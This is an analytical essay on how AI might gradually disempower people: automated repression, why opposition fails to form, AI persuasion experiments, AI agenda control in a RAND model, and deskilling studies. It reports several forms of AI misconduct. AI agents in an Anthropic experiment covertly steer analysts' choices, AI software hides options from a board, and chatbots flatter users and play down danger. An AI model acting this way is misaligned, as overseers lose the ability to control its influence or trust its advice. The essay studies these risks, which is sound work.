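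An elite facing revolt can make concessions, share power or use force. Concessions made in a crisis are hard to trust because the elite can withdraw them once the unrest ends. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this is why elites have extended the vote, which is much harder to reverse than a tax cut. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of how capitalism has survived, builds on their model and cites evidence that European countries extended the vote between 1820 and 1938 when the threat of revolution rose. It also cites Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in Germany in the 1880s while banning the socialist party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

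Automation makes force more attractive to the elite. Suppose the rich are a tenth of the population and hold 40 of every 100 units of income. If a democratic government taxed everyone at 30% and shared the money out equally, the rich would pay 12 units and get 3 back, losing just under a quarter of their income. If they held 80 units and the tax rate were 60%, they would pay 48 and get 6 back, losing more than half. The elite would therefore accept a much higher cost of repression in the second case, and machines would also make repression cheaper. In the model, elites in very unequal dictatorships choose repression over democracy. High inequality also threatens existing democracies, because it gives the rich more reason to support a coup.

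### Automated police and armies

Repression has always depended on people who might refuse to carry it out. In June 1989, the Chinese army obeyed orders to crush the protests in Tiananmen Square, but that December Romania's army changed sides and the Ceaușescu regime fell. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a police force and army of drones and robots designed to follow orders with total loyalty. Insiders, the companies that built the machines, or foreign hackers could still turn these forces against him through hidden instructions or a cyberattack.

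The best evidence that AI already helps to suppress unrest comes from China in the 2010s. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) combined records of local unrest with government contracts for facial recognition. They found that police agencies bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest. To test whether the technology worked, they used the weather, which affects how much people protest. Weather that usually brings people out raised unrest less in places where the police already had more of this technology. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from local wealth or modernity. Police agencies that bought more facial recognition later hired fewer officers, and more of their staff worked at desks.

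Beraja and colleagues show that AI reduces protest at the margin in China, a state that already had many other means of control. They do not conclude that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

Democracies now use similar tools. At youth-led protests in Delhi in the summer of 2026, police used vans with live facial recognition to scan the crowds. The New Indian Express' *When the state never forgets* says that Delhi's police acquired such software in 2018 to trace missing children, and were reportedly using it at political gatherings within a year. According to earlier official disclosures, they treated any match above 80% similarity as a positive identification. The News Minute's *Jantar Mantar to farmer protests*, an opinion piece very critical of the government, says that the police registered ten cases using footage from AI cameras. The surveillance did not end the protests, and a challenge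 to it is before the Delhi High Court.

London's police have scanned crowds at two large demonstrations, and Hungary's authorities did the same at the 2025 Budapest Pride march, according to TechRadar's *The end of anonymous protest*. In June 2026, AFP's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* quoted the head of the London force as saying that policing will fail unless it can use technology to keep pace with criminals. More than 1,000 US police and other public safety agencies had permission by February 2026 to fly autonomous drones, according to records cited in Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. These reports show how quickly the equipment is spreading, but they don't measure how many people stay away from protests because of it.

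Software can also do the reading that once required a large secret police force. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) describes Russia's Oculus project, which automatically detects banned text online and monitors the people who share it. The Stasi needed officers and informants for this kind of work, and any of them could have refused or told others about it.

### How one loss leads to another

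People who lose their wages also have less money for unions, parties and newspapers, so they find it harder to oppose laws that let companies automate further. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, those systems may persuade them that handing more decisions to AI is sensible. These economic, political and cultural losses can reinforce one another, even if each would be manageable alone.

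Tom Davidson, the Forethought researcher who expects people to live as owners, asks why the three don't reinforce each other in the good direction, since they start out good. Rich citizens could pay for media that serve them and elect governments that protect their wealth. The feedback can work both ways, so the argument needs something to start the decline, which for most people could be the loss of wages.

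In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit replies that culture could start the decline even among the rich, because it shapes what people want. He points to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people who live on what their posts earn. The accounts influence right-wing debate in America and, he says, even the opinions of Elon Musk, who is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. Davidson answers that people would still own the AI systems that produce culture. But another reply notes that the owners may just be shareholders in companies competing for clicks, and that people already produce clickbait for money.

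Redistribution can leave people with more goods but less influence. Someone living on a state payment depends on a single payer, and politicians can attach conditions to the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys ways to share income as labour's share falls, up to a final stage in which AI makes all the essential decisions. At that stage, the policies would help people only if the state still had some reason to maintain them. *Position* therefore urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. But a state that relied on this tax would need its citizens' work even less.

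Davidson suggests giving everyone a sum from AI taxes to invest, with a law that lets them spend only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on the government deciding each year to pay them. They would still need the state to respect their property, but a government would find it harder to seize millions of investment accounts openly than to let a benefit fall behind inflation.

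### Would the leaders lose power too?

Davidson accepts that states may stop serving citizens whose work they don't need. He objects that this would leave power with a small number of people, whereas Kulveit and colleagues expect humans in general to lose it. A few countries and a few companies lead in AI, and by his count dozens of people control them. If AI systems do what they are told, these people can have truthful, superhuman advisers to warn them if they are about to lose control. They would badly want to avoid that, and they are few enough to make a deal. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a reason to keep their word. Davidson finds it hard to see how, in practice, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies would end up powerless.

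Kulveit doubts that dozens of people control these institutions. A president or chief executive often serves the institution as much as he directs it, and he loses his post if he stops serving it. In Kulveit's view, if the government's AI systems served the state in general, the people at the top might end up approving decisions they hadn't made. If the systems served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, and Kulveit expects both officials and citizens to fight that. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't foresee the first outcome and change the systems' goals. A leader in a constitutional state might not have the authority to do so, but a dictator would.

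Another of Davidson's critics, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that leaders could give up power knowingly. A ruler might agree to let his AI system take over his domain after a century of wealth and power. Once some leaders make such bargains, their rivals have to match them or lose out in the meantime. Leaders who want to stop this also have to agree on how to divide the gains from cooperation, and no division is obviously correct. Good advice may not help much either, since political leaders today regularly choose bad advisers and listen to them.

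In Davidson's own version of the opposing case, about twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that tell unwelcome truths, and eventually their own managers have none to consult. Countries can't verify one another's promises, because one side's AI system would have to inspect the other's training data and code, which the other side would refuse to reveal for fear of losing secrets. People adopt beliefs that justify what competition already rewards, including the belief that machines deserve to inherit the future. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, but he still doubts that the danger is large, partly because companies have strong reasons to keep truthful systems for their own use.

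A reader in the same discussion compares the cultural part to the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire even though he attacked its privileges, because no writer on its own side was as witty. Some aristocrats were persuaded and willingly gave up powers. AI systems could win over today's rulers in the same way. But the reader points out that wit would no longer be scarce, so people who wanted humans to stay in charge could produce equally attractive material with a small fraction of the money.

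Davidson is more convincing than his critics about leaders whose AI systems are truthful and obedient, because the critics haven't described in detail how all of these leaders would lose control. The critics are more convincing when they question the conditions he assumes. Companies may not sell truthful systems, and leaders may ignore the systems' advice or be unable to act on it. If those conditions fail, the leaders could lose power after everyone else has.

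The dispute changes less for ordinary citizens than it might seem to. Davidson himself thinks power is more likely to go to a few humans, which would already end most people's hold over the state. Carvalho (2025), however, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, sees only a tail risk that AI will concentrate the economy enough to break democratic institutions, and thinks it may instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

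## Why opposition may never form

People who stood to lose their income and influence could vote or strike against the change while governments and employers still needed them. But large groups often do nothing about something nearly all their members dislike. Social scientists have several explanations for this, none of which assumes people are stupid or indifferent.

### Leaving it to others

The economist Mancur Olson gave the best-known explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a law to slow automation would be worth $20,000 to each of a million office workers. Campaigning would cost one of them $100 in time and money and raise the law's chance of passing by one in a million, so her effort would be worth two cents to her. If the law passes, she benefits whether or not she campaigned, so she is better off not campaigning. If the others reason the same way, nobody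 campaigns, even though the law would be worth $20 billion to them together.

Opposition may never form because of the free-rider problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, this problem tends to arise when what each person gets depends mainly on what others contribute, when the burden of contributing outweighs what she gains from it, and when her decision to contribute has little effect on whether others do. The problem is worse in larger groups. David Hume observed in the 18th century that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he backs out. He thought a thousand people could hardly do it, since each would look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

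Lobbying makes more financial sense for a small group with a lot at stake. A company that would lose $1 billion under the law, and could cut its chance of passing by one percentage point, would gain $10 million on average by lobbying. Olson argued that this is why tightly organised minorities tend to prevail over larger, looser majorities in a democracy. Only a few companies lead in AI, but they might replace the work of hundreds of millions of people.

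Gradual disempowerment encourages free riding because each step does so little harm to any one person. Suppose a town council replaces its planning officers with software. Residents pay slightly less tax and get faster answers, but can no longer argue with an official who knows their street. Hardly anyone would give up an evening to fight that, or any of the next hundred changes like it. Someone who gives up a useful AI assistant bears the whole loss herself and barely slows the process, so even a person who dreads the outcome has a reason to keep using it.

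Many people vote in national elections and join large marches, though Olson's argument, taken literally, implies that almost nobody would. Most people care about their reputation and self-respect, which can motivate them to take part. Olson also pointed out that organisations can attract members with private benefits, such as cheaper insurance for union members. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found communities that looked after shared natural resources without state control or private ownership. But in experiments, people feel less pressure to do their share as the group grows, and Ostrom's communities were mostly small enough for people to monitor each other.

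### Waiting for others to start

Many people would join a protest if enough others joined first. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, defines a person's threshold as the number of others who must act before she will. Thresholds differ because people differ in what they hope to gain and in how much they fear arrest or losing their jobs. Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join, because everyone else would need to see at least two rioters first.

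The two crowds are almost identical, yet a newspaper would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what a crowd does.

Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. In general, if a share r of the crowd is acting now, the share acting next will be F(r), and the movement stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also considers a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. Under this rule, about four people protest if the standard deviation is 12, and nearly everyone does if it is 13. A country could therefore look calm even when it is very close to mass opposition.

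When harm comes slowly, a protest is less likely to grow beyond the first few people. Suppose that automation hurts a different ten of Granovetter's 100 people each year, chosen at random, and that they get used to the loss within the year. Only those ten would consider protesting. The chance that they include both the person with threshold 0 and the person with threshold 1 is 1 in 110, so in almost every year at most one person would protest. If people stayed angry, all 100 would have a grievance after ten years, and the whole crowd would join. Slowness prevents opposition in this example only because people get used to their losses, as Forster's characters do.

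Crowds also need an occasion to protest. A stolen election or a sudden rise in the price of bread gives everyone the same reason to act on the same day, and someone to blame. Gradual disempowerment might never provide such a day, because each handover is small and useful to somebody. There might also be nobody obvious to blame, since the owner of Hammer Co. would rather have kept his staff and his customers only bought the cheaper hammer.

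The threshold model is easier to apply after an uprising than before one, because nobody can observe thresholds in advance. In the critique *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, Slee (2012) notes that cascade models were among the most popular explanations of the Arab Spring. Real crowds may also be less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds than the crowds in Granovetter's model. When Macy and Evtushenko (2020) added a little randomness to what each person does, the outcome depended less on that mix. If people sometimes act slightly before their threshold is reached, somebody may fill the gap that stopped the second riot.

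### Keeping quiet

People also conceal what they want. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification, and argues in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that it can keep an unpopular arrangement in place for decades. For example, a woman who privately opposes a regime might praise it in public to protect her job. Her neighbours hear her, conclude that few others share their doubts, and keep quiet too. When a few people speak out, they make it safer for others to do so, and opposition can appear suddenly. Kuran's cases include the fall of communism in Eastern Europe in 1989. In an East German survey the following year, about three-quarters of respondents said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

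An office worker who fears her employer's AI tools may have good reason to sound enthusiastic about them, especially if her manager promotes the people who use them most. But democracies don't imprison people for disliking AI, and anonymous polls let them say so, so hidden dislike is a weaker explanation for a lack of opposition here than it was in East Germany. In autumn 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was already writing in *AI #188* and *AI #189* of a "preference cascade" on AI safety, citing shifts in public opinion, hearings in Congress and a resignation.

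Silence may matter more among the people building AI. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, published "The Silent Consensus" in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026. The essay grew out of a lecture at Harvard and gives his own views, not necessarily the company's. Ball says the technology industry has plenty of ideas about flying cars and fusion, but very few about how institutions will work once machines can run them better than people can. He says he most often encounters the view that humans will give up their leading place in the world. Some of those who hold it look forward to this and others are resigned to it, but most don't say it openly.

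Ball thinks people accept human obsolescence because they find it very hard to imagine a future in which humans stay in charge alongside far more intelligent machines. He does not describe a secret plan. He says "I despise the silent consensus" and wants people to discuss it openly. But he also regards the usual reassurance that AI is a mere tool without real understanding as denial.

Ball's claim is one insider's impression, and it is hard to test because he takes the silence as a sign that the consensus exists. But he has identified a cause of inaction that free riding, thresholds and fear don't cover. People can dislike an outcome, say so freely, and still not organise because they have no alternative to campaign for.

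### When ideas no longer need people

In the arguments so far, people keep the same wishes but fail to act on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the wishes could change as well. They treat culture as a population of ideas, habits and beliefs that compete to spread. Some spread because they help the people who hold them, as recipes and craft skills do. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, as parasites do. But all have needed human carriers, which has limited the harm they could do. For example, the Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, had thousands of members in the 19th century and now have a handful, because they had no children and attracted too few converts.

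AI could remove this limit. If machines write most of what people read and watch, and also read and pass on each other's work, an idea can thrive because machines handle it easily. An ideology could ruin its believers and still persist as long as machines kept producing and circulating it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect culture to change faster, leaving people less time to develop the kind of wariness they slowly acquired towards spam and social media propaganda. Their small early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing became training data, and users could later draw out similar behaviour from other companies' models with a few lines of text.

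In the milder outcome, human culture flourishes but matters less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, many of which have new tools, wider audiences and stronger ties with one another, but little influence over the states around them.

Some evidence suggests that AI writing tools already push opinion in particular directions. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* describes a study in which researchers asked language models to improve social media posts while keeping their meaning. The models still shifted the posts, for instance towards gun control and feminism and away from atheism and the death penalty. Models from different companies tended to lean the same way. These small shifts accumulated across the network in simulations using real social network data, but nobody has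 yet measured such a shift in a real population.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people can shape culture as its audience even if they no longer make it. He argues that people exploited by AI will visibly do badly and lose status, that others will copy those who are flourishing, and that few will choose an ideology that calls for their death. This is a good reply to worries about addictive videos or death cults. It is weaker when the worry is that people will lose influence, because a person who lets machines make her decisions may be richer and calmer than her neighbours, and they would copy her.

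### Can machines talk people out of resisting?

Machines might also prevent opposition by persuading people directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points, although the typical canvasser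 had held about 10,000 such conversations.

AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it wrote more and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false.

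In the last experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of this wore off. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. People who had talked to AI about the charity were no more likely to give again after four and a half months.

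Quietly pacifying a public would require a machine to persuade people who, unlike these participants, had not agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. At that rate, the covert chatbot would need more than a year and a half to match one open conversation, even if none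 of its effect faded.

Open persuasion has to get people's attention first. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, the Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. One American political firm sent more than 3 million texts before the 2026 midterm elections, which led to about 35,000 conversations with voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in studies has carried over to the real world. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) also found that showing people a chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested.

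Chatbots therefore probably could not secretly talk a whole population out of its objections to AI within a few months. A slow change in culture is harder to rule out. An experiment of this kind compares users of different chatbots, so it would miss an influence that reached everyone through all media at once. Eight weeks is also a short test when gradual disempowerment might take decades.

Opposition could also weaken without anyone changing sides. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not make anyone more confident. People who are less sure of their views are probably less willing to take risks for them.

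Covert influence can be much stronger when people use AI to make a decision than when they chat with it. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used the company's Claude Code to judge whether a farm advice programme worked. They made four choices of method, each between two defensible options. The researchers had secretly chosen at random which option each analyst's AI agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Those who began with the opposite view changed their minds in 60% of cases, yet 52% of all the analysts felt that the final recommendation was mostly their own.

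The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so agents may influence people less in everyday use. The choices were also technical ones on which few people have firm views, but handovers consist largely of such choices. A manager could dislike automation as much as ever and still approve it one department at a time, on the advice of a system she believes she is directing.

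### Truthful advisers and time to respond

Davidson is more hopeful about gradual disempowerment. He thinks it is urgent to prepare for a machine takeover or a coup, because either may be impossible to stop by the time people can see it. Gradual disempowerment would unfold in the open, and people could study it as it happened with the help of very capable AI systems. Truthful systems would warn them where it was leading. If everyone were about to lose everything, they would all have an enormous incentive to act.

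The last step faces Olson's problem, because an enormous incentive for humanity as a whole can be tiny for each person. But AI could also make organising much easier. People could tell a trusted system in confidence that they will strike if, say, 50 others do, and it could announce the strike once enough people had committed to meet one another's conditions. This would help Granovetter's second crowd, whose 100 members are each willing to act if the other 99 do, and who fail only because nobody will be second. It would also help people who are afraid to be the first to say what they think.

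It is less certain that people would have such advisers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), on Princeton's CITP Blog, reports a test with 160 American users just before the midterms. Each asked ChatGPT the same questions with its memory of past conversations on and then off. With memory on, the answers leaned further towards the user's own party, though only by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The chatbot almost never told anyone how to vote, and the slant seems to have come from what its answers emphasised. A bias this small wouldn't keep anyone from hearing a warning, but it is in the direction critics of Davidson would expect.

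Davidson's own version of the opposing case goes much further. In it, customers prefer AI systems that flatter them, and the systems most people choose are accurate about anything users can check but play down the long-term danger. A minority keeps using truthful systems and passes on the warnings those systems give, but everyone else takes the warnings as an attack on their own status. Rigorous studies show which systems are more reliable, but the majority ignores the studies.

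David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that governments would let citizens use the most capable AI systems. In an interview recorded in August 2025 with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he argued that states would fear AI that could organise an effective protest or a coup. He still expects opposition, because if 30% or 40% of people had no work, they would have time to block roads all day. He thinks governments would respond by restricting civil liberties. Voters might keep electing politicians who promised to protect jobs and human oversight, but competition with other countries would prevent those politicians from keeping their promises. In Duvenaud's account, the main obstacle is that people who notice the problem cannot coordinate to stop it, as has happened before major wars.

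Davidson finds the ozone layer an encouraging precedent. In 1974, two chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy it. The products were useful, the harm would fall on the whole world, and for a decade most governments did little. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. People can evidently act together against a slow and widely shared harm. But the hole was a clear warning, and manufacturers could develop other gases that worked as well. Nobody has a substitute for AI that would do the same work without making people less necessary.

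The alarm might also come too late. Duvenaud thinks there could be a long period in which people live in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them, and that serious conflict would begin only when land or energy ran short. By then, people might have little leverage left and might have forgotten how to do the work themselves. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British academic David Collingridge argued more generally that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is new and easy to change, and that by the time they are plain, changing it has become slow and expensive.

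## How delegation wears away the ability to take decisions back

People who notice the danger late can still reverse course if they have the authority to overrule the machines and enough skill to do without them. Delegation can wear away both. Authority is easier to analyse because it depends on who has to agree before something happens.

### Who has to agree

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) analyse authority using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. They start from the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. On a five-member board that decides by majority, any four members form a decisive coalition,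 but not a minimal one, because three would be enough.

Moon and Boudreaux propose measuring the distribution of decisive coalitions, how many members a minimal one needs, and whether those members are people or machines. A board of five people has ten minimal coalitions, since there are ten ways to choose three people from five. Suppose the company replaces members with AI systems one at a time. After k replacements, the number of all-human minimal coalitions is the number of ways to choose three people from the remaining 5 − k.

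| Machines on the board | People only | Mixed | Machines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, but the board may hardly notice, because four people still have a comfortable majority. With two machines, the three remaining people can decide anything if they all agree, but the machines, if they vote together, need only one person's support to win. With three machines, the two remaining people can't win a vote even if they agree. They could have voted to give the earlier seats back to humans before the third replacement, but now they need a machine's consent.

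Replacing a board member with a machine removes a person from the decision and adds a machine. Moon and Boudreaux treat these as separate pathways, human disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement, because either can happen alone. If the company abolished two of the five seats and gave machines no votes, humans would still hold all the power, but any two of the remaining three people could decide. If it kept all five people and gave votes to machines as well, the people could outvote four machines by voting together, but not five.

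In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything, and nobody outside it ever affects an outcome. This amounts to the disempowerment of humanity only if the coalition includes no people. A dictatorship also has a single minimal coalition, consisting of the dictator, as does a club that requires unanimity for every decision, where the coalition is the whole club.

The board example also assumes that the machines vote independently. If each machine voted as the shareholders told it to, people would still control the company, and counting seats would be misleading. Tom Davidson disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about the same issue, whether obedient machines can take power from their owners. The model can't resolve this disagreement, although it can incorporate the result.

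### Choosing the options

Most companies can't legally appoint a machine to the board. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. But people can lose power while keeping every board seat, because AI systems may choose which options they see. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. Boudreaux considers it the most subtle of the pathways and explains in the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people wouldn't know about the options an AI had excluded.

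Suppose an insurance company's board still has five human members and must deal with slow claims. Their first choice is to train more staff, their second is to automate half of the claims department, and their last is to automate all of it. Software prepares a shortlist, drops the training plan because it costs the most, and sends the board the other two options. The board votes unanimously to automate half the department.

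Any three directors can still choose between the options on the shortlist, but no group of directors can adopt the training plan, because they don't know about it. The software can veto any option it can hide, so a decisive coalition for the training plan would have to include the software. Anyone who looked only at the votes would miss this veto and conclude that the directors were still in full control.

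Software could also steer the result without hiding anything, by setting the order of the votes. Suppose a hospital board has money for a scanner, a clinic or more nurses. Two members rank them in that order. Two others prefer the clinic, then the nurses, then the scanner. The fifth prefers the nurses, then the scanner, then the clinic. The scanner beats the clinic by three votes to two, the clinic beats the nurses by four to one, and the nurses beat the scanner by three to two. If the board votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the third option always wins.

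If the board first votes between the clinic and the nurses, the clinic wins and then loses to the scanner. Starting with the scanner against the clinic gets the hospital more nurses, and starting with the nurses against the scanner gets it the clinic. As long as the members vote for what they prefer, whoever sets the order of the votes can produce any of the three results.

Committee chairs and civil servants have always influenced decisions by drafting the options, and a board that distrusts its shortlist can ask someone else for another. Boudreaux lays out his own ideas before he asks an AI model anything, because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it gives him. Both remedies work only while somebody on the board knows enough to notice that a good option is missing, and they would work less well if every possible adviser used the same few AI systems.

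Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A falling override rate is hard to interpret, because people may have stopped thinking or the advice may have improved. If the advice has improved, people make better decisions at first but get less practice at deciding for themselves.

Boudreaux gives three reasons why the loss might be irreversible: AI systems in control might not give power back, people might no longer have the expertise to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be slow and costly. The board example illustrates only the first. Whether people would lose their expertise is a question about human beings that can't be settled mathematically.

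*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates institutions that spend their money and their best analysts' time on visible crises until they can no longer afford to rebuild what they have lost. They reach this point within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with some common safeguards. The institutions are imaginary, so these figures are not forecasts. The model is useful mainly for the idea of a threshold below which rebuilding costs more than any institution will pay.

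### Losing skills to a machine

Deskilling is the loss of a human ability because a machine now does the work. The best-known evidence that AI causes it comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it in the three months after.

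Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated without it. But they compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, and other things changed between those periods. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with high rates, which can happen by chance. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided in the first. Patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas, although the fall in unaided detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

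A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, while and after they used AI software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations at the start and 27.2% at the end. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

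The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after the software is removed. Their trial could also have missed a decline in finding very small polyps, and some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. If the effect is real but wears off within months, doctors could take this work back without much trouble.

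People who are still learning a skill could lose more, because they may never acquire it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had access to an AI assistant that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

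This experiment excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. In a second experiment, which tested everyone before the AI appeared, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Participants also received the same pay whether or not they solved anything, so some may have given up on problems they could have done. The experiments show that about ten minutes of help can make people do slightly worse straight afterwards, but not that the effect lasts.

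The results varied with how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the initial test.

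*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several other experiments. Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a quiz than those who learned it without, and did not finish significantly faster. In a study of 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to an AI assistant instead raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains went mostly to participants who had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they no longer had the assistant.

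A field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025, gives firmer evidence because the researchers, not the students, chose the kind of help. High school students who practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4 did worse in a later exam without it, while a version designed to give hints avoided most of the harm. AI doesn't have to make learners less capable, but a student with a deadline has a reason to ask for the answer, as does an employee whose firm is competing on speed.

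The longest record comes from *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI doing the work for them improved more slowly, except for those who appeared on the rosters of two major student competitions. Codeforces doesn't enforce any restriction on AI, so users' results there may also reflect help from AI. The exception is still plausible, because those competitions forbid AI, which gives entrants a reason to learn to manage without it.

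People's work looks good while they have AI, so an employer that measures only finished work might not notice their abilities declining until the system fails or the employer tries to replace it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that participants' performance with AI systematically overstated what they could do later without it. Those who had asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Weaker participants may have been more likely to ask, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

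### Letting a chatbot judge

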